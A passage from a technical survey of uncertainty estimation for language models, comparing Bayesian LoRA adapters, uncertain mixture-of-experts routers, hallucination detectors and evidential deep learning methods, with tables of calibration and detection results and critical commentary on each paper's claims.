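(‖M‖² + ‖Ω‖²) / (2σ²) − Σ log Ωᵢⱼ

This penalty is smallest when every mean is zero and every standard deviation equals σ, which the designers choose. Training narrows a weight's spread only if random changes to that weight worsen predictions on the fine-tuning data. One draw per training step is enough, and at test time the system averages over ten draws.

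Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on several sets of questions with fixed answer options. Winogrande has questions about which of two names fits a gap in a sentence, ARC and OpenBookQA have school science questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The cells give accuracy and calibration error in percent.

| Method | Winogrande (small) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
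|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 69.0 / 29.8 | 69.1 / 29.0 | 85.7 / 13.1 | 81.5 / 12.6 | 86.5 / 3.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 69.2 / 4.2 | 66.8 / 16.3 | 80.1 / 33.3 | 82.1 / 8.7 | 87.0 / 1.3 |
| BLoB, means only | 70.9 / 20.6 | 70.8 / 20.6 | 86.7 / 9.4 | 82.7 / 8.4 | 86.8 / 2.5 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 69.1 / 9.4 | 68.8 / 9.6 | 85.6 / 3.6 | 81.5 / 3.8 | 87.0 / 1.4 |

An ordinary adapter trained on a small dataset is badly overconfident, and BLoB removes most of this calibration error. Part of the improvement comes from training with noise, because the mean weights alone are better calibrated than an ordinary adapter. Sampling the weights accounts for the rest but lowers accuracy by one or two points on most of the datasets. An ensemble of three separately trained adapters barely helped on Winogrande, where its calibration error was 28.5%. Laplace-LoRA was erratic. It did best on Winogrande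 and worst on ARC-Easy, and on ARC-Challenge it worked only with its own training settings.

To test unfamiliar questions, the researchers fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and moved to other subjects. These are the calibration errors in percent.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 22.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 29.6 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 7.6 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
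| Laplace-LoRA | 5.8 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 18.3 |

Here BLoB has no clear lead over the other two methods. On college physics it answered 32% of the questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25%. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 50% with BLoB and about 58% with the ordinary adapter. So BLoB made the model less confident on material it hardly knew, but its confidence was still far above its accuracy.

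BLoB uses the same weight distribution for every question, although its effect on the prediction varies. *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) makes the distribution depend on the input. It places a small random matrix E between the adapter matrices B and A, so that W = W₀ + BEA. With rank 8, E has only 64 entries. In each layer, a network with 64 hidden units takes the current input and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of E. The network's size depends on the rank, not the model's width, so it adds very little computation to each pass, though the system still averages ten draws. Rahmati and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy than earlier methods when fine-tuning data are scarce.

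Rahmati and colleagues also state that C-LoRA models only aleatoric uncertainty. The small network learns how much the answers to a given kind of input vary, but there is no second set of weights whose output could be compared with its own. On an unfamiliar question, its output is an extrapolation. They suggest adding epistemic uncertainty by making A, B or the network's own weights uncertain. In its current form, C-LoRA may improve confidence scores, but it does not target the limits of the model's knowledge.

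### The methods under one protocol

Most papers on uncertain adapters use the same few multiple-choice datasets. Samplawski and colleagues found that many of these datasets leave little for an adapter to learn. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On such datasets, a complex Bayesian adapter mostly corrects the confidence of answers the model could already give, and methods that need less compute can do that.

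Temperature scaling takes the least compute. It divides all the scores by one number T before softmax. If the model is overconfident, a T above 1 flattens its probabilities without changing which answer ranks first. The user chooses T on labelled questions held out from training. Samplawski and colleagues ran all the methods on the same models, using ten samples for each method that needs sampling. The table gives calibration errors in percent for Qwen3-8B. ScalaBL is related to BLoB but treats only one number per rank as uncertain, which makes eight for each adapted matrix.

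| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande, 160 training examples | Winogrande, 10,234 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 5.6 | 7.9 | 26.4 | 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.3 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 5.7 | 6.5 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1 | 42.9 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 3.3 | 3.0 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 2.6 | 3.6 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

Temperature scaling with a single number does about as well as BLoB on three of the four tests. On Winogrande, it benefited from the benchmark's validation set of 30,164 examples. Someone with only 160 training examples would not have that many to spare, although fitting one number should take far fewer. Laplace-LoRA's calibration error of 42.9% on ARC-Challenge must be mostly underconfidence, since it answered 88% of the questions correctly and could overstate its accuracy by at most 12 points on average.

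A model can also have a low calibration error when fine-tuning has failed. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was fine-tuned with BLoB on 640 Winogrande examples, its calibration error was only 1.6%, compared with 40.1% for an ordinary adapter. But its accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as chance, while the ordinary adapter reached 57.4%. The penalty had apparently kept the adapter from learning the task, so the model gave each name a probability of about 50%, which matched its accuracy but didn't help it choose between them.

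The sampled methods run the whole model once for each draw, so ten draws take far longer than a single pass. The draws run one after another, so they need no more memory than an ordinary adapter. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated passes but is still slower than an ordinary adapter. Its memory use also grows so quickly with model size that Samplawski and colleagues consider it hard to scale.

Bayesian adapters did better when the task included selecting which examples to learn from. The researchers created a set of plots, each with four candidate equations, and gave Qwen3-VL-8B ten labelled examples. In every round they trained a new adapter, used mutual information to measure how much its draws disagreed about each of 1,000 unlabelled plots, and added labels for the ten with the most disagreement. For ordinary adapters, which have no distribution over weights, they selected plots by the entropy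 of the single prediction. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave the correct answers higher probability than the ordinary adapters did. This agrees with the results for the epinet on BERT, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing better examples from that of overfitting less to the few available. Samplawski and colleagues favour reduced overfitting as the explanation for ScalaBL's especially good results.

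They also added noise to medical images until the images were nearly unreadable to the model. The ordinary adapter remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did nearly as well. They recommend temperature scaling for a well-calibrated classifier, and a Bayesian adapter when the base model has little knowledge of the task and there are few training examples.

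### What an adapter's spread leaves out

These methods put the distribution over A and B, and its width depends on the fine-tuning data. The facts learned in pretraining are in W₀, which is identical in every draw. If a model fine-tuned on school science is asked which country an invented building is in, W₀ probably promotes a list of countries, as it would for a real building, and every draw inherits that list. If the random part of the adapter has little effect on such questions, all the draws will give the same false country. If it has a large effect, the draws will also disagree about which country the Colosseum is in, although W₀ contains the answer.

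On the largest Winogrande training set, all the methods in the benchmark performed alike, with or without a distribution. Bayesian theory predicts this, because more data raise the curvature F and narrow the spread. But the spread narrows because the model has become familiar with the fine-tuning task. The gaps left by pretraining remain, since 10,000 sentences with missing names teach a model nothing about rare buildings.

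The usual measurements would not reveal this problem, because accuracy, calibration error and the probability of the correct answer all come from the averaged prediction, which contains both kinds of uncertainty. Of these adapter experiments, only the one on choosing examples used mutual information. None compared facts that occur in the pretraining text with facts that do not. A researcher could make that comparison with a model whose pretraining text is public, by fine-tuning an adapter on one subject and measuring how much the draws disagree about each kind of fact from another subject.

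Nearly all the evidence also comes from questions with fixed options. A model that could not recall a fact may still recognize it in a list, and the answer is a single token, so averaging ten draws is easy. In free text, ten draws would produce ten differently worded answers, and another program would have to compare their meanings, as in semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues say using BLoB for text generation needs further investigation.

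### Where uncertainty enters a router

Mixture-of-experts models also allow a probability distribution over expert routing. Each mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The total number of weights can therefore grow with little effect on the computation per token. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every openly available model in the top fifty of a popular leaderboard used this design when the paper was written.

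The router multiplies the token's vector u by a matrix Wᵣ, which gives one score per expert. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the router keeps the K most probable experts. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities. If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, their probabilities are 57%, 21%, 19% and 3%. With K = 2, the first two process the token. Raising the third score by slightly more than 0.1 would replace the second expert with the third, but the model's output doesn't indicate how close the choice was.

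Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, argues that such a choice can do serious damage, because an error in an early layer spreads through all the later ones. The thesis compares six ways of making the router of a 3-billion-parameter model uncertain, and groups them by the stage at which randomness enters:

- In the router's weights, the system uses several versions of Wᵣ, for example by dropping random entries or by training several routers.
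- In the scores, a small network reads the token and predicts how uncertain each expert's score is.
- In the selection, a small network predicts a temperature for each token, and the router picks its experts at random from the resulting probabilities.

Li found that this framework made routing more stable and improved both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar questions. *Variational Routing*, which Li wrote with the thesis supervisor, extends the work to three models.

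For the second approach, the scores are

scores = uWᵣ + Δ(u) + L(u)ε

Δ(u) is a learned correction, ε is random noise, and L(u) is a matrix that sets the size of the noise and lets the scores of similar experts rise and fall together. As in BLoB, a penalty pulls the correction toward zero and the noise toward a set variance, here 1. At test time the router draws many sets of scores, averages the probabilities they give, and then chooses its K experts once.

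Because of that last step, the method takes little compute, but the uncertainty means something different. The draws are used only inside the router, so the model still produces one prediction and there are no competing answers to compare. Li and Wicker instead measure uncertainty by the total variance of the scores.

With the third approach, the router divides its scores by the learned temperature. At a temperature of 2, the four probabilities above become 42%, 25%, 24% and 9%, so a random draw would often include the third expert. Training rewards high temperatures unless they make the predictions worse. This method needs no averaging, but unless the initial settings are chosen carefully, the temperature can collapse and cause training to fail.

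### Calibration and unfamiliar subjects

Li and Wicker fine-tuned Granite-MoE (3 billion parameters), Qwen-MoE (2.7 billion) and DeepSeek-MoE (16 billion) on OpenBookQA. The cells give accuracy and calibration error in percent.

| Router | Granite-MoE | Qwen-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 / 25.2 | 80.4 / 12.7 | 80.2 / 16.8 |
| Random selection, one fixed temperature | 71.6 / 10.7 | 81.7 / 10.2 | 80.8 / 14.6 |
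| Dropout in the router's weights | 73.4 / 3.7 | 79.8 / 6.4 | 79.4 / 10.3 |
| Uncertain scores | 74.0 / 1.5 | 80.2 / 1.4 | 80.0 / 5.4 |
| Learned temperature | 73.6 / 5.2 | 81.8 / 2.2 | 79.8 / 6.0 |

The paper's headline 94% reduction in calibration error comes from using uncertain scores on Granite-MoE. On DeepSeek-MoE the reduction was 68%. Simple dropout achieved 85% on Granite-MoE, so much of the benefit there comes from adding almost any noise to the router. The fixed temperature in the second row applies to the choice of experts. Li and Wicker do not list ordinary temperature scaling of the final answer among their baselines, although it was hard to beat in the tests of adapters.

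The added computation is small. For Granite-MoE with ten modified layers and 35 draws, uncertain scores added 1.07% and the learned temperature 0.67%. Methods that vary the router's weights added 2.32% because they repeat the router's matrix multiplication for every draw. Ten draws of a Bayesian adapter take about ten times as much computation as a single pass. The new routers' choices also changed less when the researchers added noise to Qwen-MoE's inputs. The overlap between the experts chosen before and after was 0.61 for both new routers and 0.53 for the ordinary one, where 1 means identical choices.

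The test on unfamiliar subjects used Granite-MoE fine-tuned on OpenBookQA to check whether a signal could separate OpenBookQA questions from those of other sets. AUROC here is the chance that a question from another set gets a higher uncertainty score than one from OpenBookQA, whether or not the model answers either correctly.

| Router and signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
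| Ordinary, entropy of expert probabilities | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Dropout, variance of scores | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Uncertain scores, variance of scores | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Learned temperature, entropy of expert probabilities | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Learned temperature, the temperature itself | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The variance of the scores detects a change of subject from school science to medicine or law fairly well, but this doesn't show that it detects whether the model can answer a question. A model that learned a lot about law in pretraining would ideally show little uncertainty about an easy legal question, yet this test counts it as a success when the router flags one. The test also doesn't count it as a success when the router flags an OpenBookQA question that the model gets wrong. The learned temperature, intended to measure how ambiguous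 a token is, could not distinguish any of the sets on its own.

A router's uncertainty also might not match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Two experts may handle a token equally well, which makes the choice between them uncertain but harmless. A rare surname may be routed with high confidence to the experts that process surnames, even if none of them has stored anything about that person. Li and Wicker acknowledge that all the tests in *Variational Routing* are multiple-choice, and they leave longer answers to future work.

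### Signals inside ordinary expert blocks

An unmodified mixture of experts already computes many quantities that could indicate a false statement. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, collect these quantities without placing a probability distribution over any part of the model. Their detector, InnerExpert, is a small classifier attached to a frozen model as an auxiliary head. It is the only method here that its designers tested on free text.

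For each token, the classifier receives the entropy of the router's probabilities, the similarity between the outputs of the chosen experts, and several measures of how evenly the model has used its experts so far in the answer. It also receives summaries of the hidden states and attention, which any transformer provides. It then estimates the probability that the token belongs to a false statement. The score for a whole answer is the highest probability given to any of its tokens.

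The training questions came from a news quiz and covered 2024 and 2025. The language model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document and once without, and another model, GLM-5.1, marked the false passages. Fonseca and colleagues tested the detector on 365 quiz questions from the first half of 2026 and on 200 questions from each of four other sets. These are the average AUROC values for OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and Gemma 4, which has 128 plus one that every token uses. Both route each token to eight experts.

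| Method or signal | OLMoE, answers | Gemma 4, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert (decision-tree version) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without expert signals | 0.85 | 0.90 | – | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares five sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Hidden-state score alone | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Evenness of expert use alone (Gini impurity) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
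| Similarity of expert outputs alone | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Router entropy alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The combined detector works well, but high router uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that a model lacks knowledge. On Gemma 4, router entropy had an AUROC of 0.33, which means it was usually lower in answers with false statements than in correct ones. Greater similarity between the experts' outputs was associated with false statements in one model and with correct answers in the other. A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn which direction applies to its model, while a method that assumes high router entropy indicates missing knowledge would be wrong for Gemma 4.

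InnerExpert scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the test using news from 2026, which seems ideal for finding facts missing from pretraining. But a detector could score highly on this test by noticing whether a document is present. The test mixes answers written with and without a document, and a model that has never encountered an event will usually get it right with the document and invent something without it. The test sets without documents are a better guide. InnerExpert scored between 0.83 and 0.94 on them with OLMoE and between 0.84 and 0.97 with Gemma 4, so the presence of documents cannot explain most of its success.

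Answer length might explain some of these results. On OLMoE, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.17, meaning that false answers generally had *higher* token probabilities than correct ones. With its sign reversed, this score would reach an AUROC of 0.83, close to HaluNet's. One possible reason false answers had higher probabilities is that long, fluent answers have high average token probabilities but more chances to include a false statement, and one false statement makes the whole answer count as false. Several of InnerExpert's inputs accumulate over the answer, so they reflect its length. A baseline that used only length would show how much length matters.

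InnerExpert needs no repeated sampling, but extracting all its signals makes generation take about three times as long. HaluNet needs much less computation and scores only 1 to 3 points lower on whole answers, though it cannot locate the false words. It is also unclear how much the experts contribute to InnerExpert's results. Fonseca and colleagues compare each signal alone with all of them combined, and the combination includes hidden-state and attention scores that need no experts. Training the same classifier on only those two types of score would show what the signals from the expert blocks add.

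## Replacing softmax with a measure of evidence

Bayesian adapters and uncertain routers vary some of a model's numbers but keep softmax, which discards the overall level of the scores at the output and in every attention layer. Some researchers have therefore changed this step so that the level counts as evidence.

### Attention that counts evidence

Ji, Song and Huang (2025), in *Credal Transformer*, argue that softmax makes attention look more certain than it is. For each token, an attention head computes a score s for every one of the L tokens it can attend to. Softmax then distributes a total weight of one, even if none of those tokens is a good match. The Credal Transformer treats exp(s) as an amount of evidence and adds one to it:

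αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) + 1

weight of token j = αⱼ / Σₖ αₖ

U = L / Σₖ αₖ

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. When every α equals one, all sets of weights are equally likely, which represents having no evidence. As the α values grow, the distribution narrows around its mean. The attention head uses that mean as its weights, so it needs no random draws. Since the α values add up to L plus the total evidence, the uncertainty U also equals 1 / (1 + average evidence per token). U is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as the evidence grows.

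Here are two sets of scores for four tokens.

| | Scores 2, 0, 0, 0 | Scores −3, −5, −5, −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax weights | 0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Evidence | 7.39, 1, 1, 1 | 0.050, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007 |
| Sum of the α values | 14.39 | 4.07 |
| New weights | 0.58, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| U | 0.28 | 0.98 |

Softmax gives the same weights in both cases. In the second case, where no token matches well, the new formula instead gives nearly equal weights and a U close to 1.

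Ji and colleagues write that the Dirichlet distribution also becomes diffuse when the evidence conflicts, but the formula does not have this effect, because U measures only the amount of evidence. If two of the four tokens score 5 and the others −5, U is only 0.013, even if the two strong matches contradict each other.

### Tests on synthetic sequences

The only test of U with published figures used artificial data. Ji and colleagues trained a small classifier on sequences that followed a fixed, noisy pattern. The average U in the final layer was 0.04 for sequences like those in training, 0.14 for unfamiliar random sequences, and 0.20 for sequences drawn from a different random distribution.

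The order is right, but the values are low. A U of 0.20 corresponds to an average evidence of about 4 per token, so the network assigned substantial evidence even to pure noise. A user would have to set the threshold by experiment because U has no fixed meaning. Ji and colleagues also did not report how well an ordinary transformer's output entropy separates the same sequences, so the test does not show that the new attention was necessary.

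The change added only 4.4% to inference time and 11.6% to the time for a training step. Ji and colleagues also claim that the model makes far fewer confident errors on unanswerable questions because it can abstain, but they give no figures for this. They leave long-form text generation and very large models to future work.

### Context length and matches within the prompt

U depends on the average evidence per token, so it rises as the context gets longer. Suppose one token scores 5 and all the others score −5. U is 0.03 with four tokens and 0.87 with 1,000, although the match is just as good. A model adds a token to the context at every step as it writes, so U would tend to rise during an answer for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

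The added 1 also weakens attention in long contexts. In the example with 1,000 tokens, softmax gives the matching token 96% of the weight, while the new formula gives it 13%, because each of the 999 irrelevant tokens keeps an α of at least 1. Training could compensate with higher scores, but the score needed would depend on the text's length.

The other weakness is that attention scores measure how well tokens in the prompt match one another, whereas the facts are probably in the feed-forward layers, which the Credal Transformer does not change. If the subject is an invented building, the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described could still match strongly, and their U would be low. Attention may carry some information about missing facts, since Vazhentsev and colleagues saw it drop at a false word. Nobody seems to have compared U on real and invented subjects, which would be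 a simple test.

A large model would also produce a separate U for each token at every attention head in every layer. Many of these values would be high for harmless reasons, because a head may not be relevant to a particular sentence. The method seems better suited to questions about a supplied document. If nothing in the document matches the question, low attention scores would indicate a gap in the document, not in the model's parametric knowledge.

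### Feeding dropout uncertainty back into attention

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, keep softmax but change the scores that go into it. Their method works on a model that is already trained and leaves its weights alone. It runs the model ten times with dropout and measures how much each token's embedding varies between runs. It then shrinks the attention scores:

new score = score × exp(−λu)

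Here u is the measured variation and λ sets the strength of the effect. Each run uses the variation measured in the runs before it. In the default version, u belongs to the attending token, so all of that token's scores shrink by the same factor and its attention spreads more evenly.

Other versions use the variation of the token that receives attention in order to give unstable tokens less weight, but this works only for positive scores. A factor of one half lowers a score of 4 to 2 but raises a score of −4 to −2, so an unstable token that was a poor match gains weight. One such version sharply reduced accuracy on one of the three main tests.

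It is also doubtful that u measures ignorance. Dropout at the 10% rate used for embeddings sets each number to zero one time in ten and otherwise divides it by 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of exactly one third of the number's absolute value. The variation in an embedding should therefore reflect the size of its entries, and a rare name with small entries would look stable. Hossain and colleagues considered this risk and checked for effects of embedding size, but when dropout is applied directly to the embedding, the link between size and variation follows from arithmetic.

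They tested the method on BERT classifiers that judge whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives calibration errors in percent.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 18.7 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Dropout, ten runs | 16.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
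| UAT-Lite, ten runs | 16.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| UAT-Lite with temperature scaling | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The paper's summary reports an average improvement of about 20%, but these figures give 10%. Plain dropout did better than UAT-Lite on all three tasks, so feeding the uncertainty back into attention seems to have made calibration slightly worse. Temperature scaling did far better than either and takes almost no time, whereas UAT-Lite made the model about 23 times slower.

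Hossain and colleagues present UAT-Lite as a complement to temperature scaling, which cannot change what the model attends to. They report that UAT-Lite improves accuracy on HANS, a test that penalizes reliance on superficial cues, and that combining the two methods makes abstention more reliable. On MedQA, the test that depends most on stored facts, the model answered only a quarter of the questions correctly with or without UAT-Lite, and UAT-Lite raised the calibration error from 3.3% to 4.0%. The method has not yet been extended to models that generate text.

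### A distribution over distributions

The Credal Transformer takes its formula from evidential deep learning, which usually applies it to the output layer. An ordinary classifier turns its K scores, one per class, into a single set of probabilities, while an evidential classifier turns them into K values of α, which together describe how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. The predicted probability of each class is its α divided by the sum of all the α values. K divided by that sum, often called vacuity, serves as the measure of ignorance.

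For a coin, α values of 1 and 1 mean that every bias is equally plausible. Values of 100 and 100 mean that the chance of heads is almost certainly close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The prediction is 50% in both cases, but vacuity is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. An evidential layer can thus express in a single pass the difference between a coin known to be fair and one whose bias is unknown, without the repeated draws of an epinet or a Bayesian adapter. The difficulty is training it to give the right α values.

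### Why single labels do not determine the evidence

Training data record which outcome occurred but not how certain the network should have been. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that minimizing a loss on such labels therefore does not train a network to report its ignorance accurately.

One common loss draws probabilities from the predicted distribution and averages the ordinary loss over the draws. Suppose a network is learning about a fair coin. If it commits fully to 50%, its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69 per toss. If it treats every bias as equally plausible, its average loss is 1. Expressing uncertainty leads to a higher loss whether the network has seen three tosses or three million, because the loss is always lowest when the network puts all its probability on one value, the share of heads it has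 seen.

Designers therefore add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from complete ignorance. This prevents the collapse into certainty, but λ then influences the network's uncertainty estimate. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and computed the best distribution for several values of λ. Each cell gives the entropy of that distribution, where 0 is full certainty and 9.97 is complete ignorance.

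| λ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

After 100 tosses, the network's uncertainty can be zero or close to its maximum, depending on λ, a number the designer chose. Uncertainty did fall with more data for the larger values of λ, so the simulation mainly shows that the level of uncertainty is arbitrary, not that it never responds to evidence.

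Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues, who had set the entropy of a fully concentrated distribution to zero when it is minus infinity. Their own analysis nevertheless leads to a stronger conclusion. They show that several popular evidential losses, in which the penalty applies to every training example, all push the network toward the same target:

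α for a class = 1 + (true probability of the class) / λ

For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, both α values should be 6, so vacuity is 2/12, or 0.17. With λ = 0.01, they should be 51, so vacuity is 0.02. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so even unlimited data would not reduce the reported ignorance. Shen and colleagues confirmed this with image classifiers, whose accuracy improved as the training set grew while their epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The measured aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, although it should depend only on the data.

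An evidential layer could still be useful if it assigned less evidence to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, since a threshold only requires the inputs to be ranked correctly. Shen and colleagues think this explains the good results in earlier papers, and describe the layers as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs. But a more recent comparison of many methods on ImageNet photographs, in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt even on that use. The two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, were worse than an ordinary single network at deciding which predictions to withhold, and among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images.

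### Evidence in next-token prediction

These tests all used images or coins. *Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) tested whether evidence values have a meaning in a tiny language model, a two-layer transformer trained to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The text was small enough for Wang to count exactly how often each eight-character context occurred in training and compare that count with the model's evidence values.

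Another problem with the usual evidential layer is that the same scores determine both the prediction and the evidence. Because every α is at least 1, a layer with K outputs can give one of them a probability of 95% only if the α values add up to at least 20 × (K − 1). This minimum is 940 for the 48 characters in this experiment and about a million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The layer therefore cannot represent a confident prediction based on little evidence, which is the most important state for a hallucination detector to report.

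Wang therefore also used a layer with two separate outputs. One gives the probabilities, and the other gives the total evidence and cannot affect the prediction. In one version, Wang also trained the second output on the counts themselves, holding out the counts for 20% of the contexts for testing. The table gives results for those held-out contexts, except in the last column, which gives the AUROC for distinguishing contexts that never occurred in training from those that did. The correlations control for the model's confidence. The third column compares pairs of contexts with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, where one context occurred at most twice and the other at least 20 times.

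| Evidence output | Correlation with count | Frequent context gets more evidence | AUROC for unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the prediction, evidential loss | −0.04 | 55% | 0.52 |
| Separate, evidential loss | 0.00 | 53% | 0.51 |
| Separate, ordinary loss and counts | 0.20 | 82% | 0.77 |

Separating the outputs did not help without the counts, because the loss still did not reward evidence that tracked the training data, which is the problem Bengs and colleagues identified. With the counts as labels, the evidence generalized to contexts whose counts the network had not seen. It also detected unseen contexts far better than the entropy of an ordinary model's predictions, which had an AUROC of 0.49.

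But the successful version did not help predict errors. Wang ranked the predictions from most to least certain and averaged the error rate as more of them were accepted. The average was 0.283 with entropy and 0.515 with vacuity. Since the model was wrong 51.7% of the time, vacuity did about as well as a random order. More than half of the errors came from contexts the model had seen, probably because many contexts allow several next characters, and seeing a context often does not remove this aleatoric uncertainty.

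For facts, exposure may matter more, since models are more likely to make things up about rare concepts and many factual questions have only one answer. Exact strings also represent facts poorly, because a text can state the same fact in many ways. Wang suggests choosing labels that suit the decision, such as a measure of how much training text has a similar meaning. The experiment covers one novel and one small model, so it shows that evidence needs its own labels but not which labels would mark the boundary of a language model's knowledge.

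### Learning evidence from several models

Another way to answer the objection is to train several models to supply the missing information. Shen and colleagues train many classifiers on different random parts of the data, then train one evidential network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of the classifiers' predictions. This network learns from whole probability distributions instead of individual labels. If the classifiers agree more as data accumulate, the evidence it learns to output should rise.

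The idea draws on *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), which compares the learned uncertainty of evidential networks to a reference distribution and finds that the two don't match. On two image datasets, the method of Shen and colleagues was the best or nearly the best evidential method at detecting unfamiliar images and at deciding which predictions to withhold. Its epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew.

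Training a single network to imitate several models moves the repeated computation from inference to training, and training several language models takes a lot of compute. The single network also inherits their weaknesses, so if they all give the same false answer, it will assign strong evidence to that answer. Pair prediction doesn't need several models, but it requires a second answer to each question, and such answers are scarce.

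### An evidential layer for a frozen model

Developers would rather add a measure of evidence to an existing language model than train a new one. But Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidential Transformation Network* that ordinary training leaves the total evidence undetermined. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, but it multiplies the evidence by about 22,000 if evidence is defined as exp(score). Developers therefore can't read evidence directly from a pretrained model's scores. For the same reason, using the Credal Transformer's formula in a pretrained model without further training would probably give meaningless values of U.

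Chun and colleagues freeze the model and add a small network that reads its last hidden state. For each input, this network predicts a distribution over multipliers A for the scores z. The system draws several multipliers, computes

α = softplus(Az) + b

for each, and averages the resulting predictions. Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the evidence positive, and b is a learned starting value that replaces the usual 1. Making A depend on the input matters because the level of the original scores can vary arbitrarily from one input to the next.

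They report better uncertainty estimates than other methods for already trained models, both in image classification and in question answering with language models, with no loss of accuracy and little extra computation. However, the small network still learns from single labels, and its designers choose the fixed total of evidence in its training target. It may rank answers well, but Bengs and colleagues' objection still applies to reading its α values as a measure of the model's knowledge.

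### A dual-side estimator

In *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine evidential methods with labels for the failures they want to detect. Their system, DUE, separately estimates whether the input is unreliable and whether the model's answer is wrong. They built it for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text as input. The model's task is to infer people's intentions from social-media posts (the MINA dataset) or from the products they buy (MIND).

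The input side checks whether the image and the text belong together. One output gives the probability p that they match, and another gives the strength of the evidence, from which DUE computes vacuity u as before. The basic risk score is

input risk = 1 − p(1 − u)

If p is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the risk is 0.19. If the evidence is weak and u is 0.8, the risk rises to 0.82, although p is unchanged. Another small network combines this risk score with other measures of similarity.

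On the model side, DUE starts from a single answer. For each token, it mixes the hidden states of the last five layers in ten random proportions, passes each mixture through the model's output layer, and computes the entropy of the averaged prediction. A small network takes the sequence of entropies and estimates the risk for the whole answer, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The network learns from labels that mark an answer as wrong when its meaning is too far from that of a reference answer.

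Finally, DUE converts both scores into probabilities of failure and combines them:

total risk = input risk + (1 − input risk) × model risk

With an input risk of 0.3 and a model risk of 0.2, the total is 0.44.

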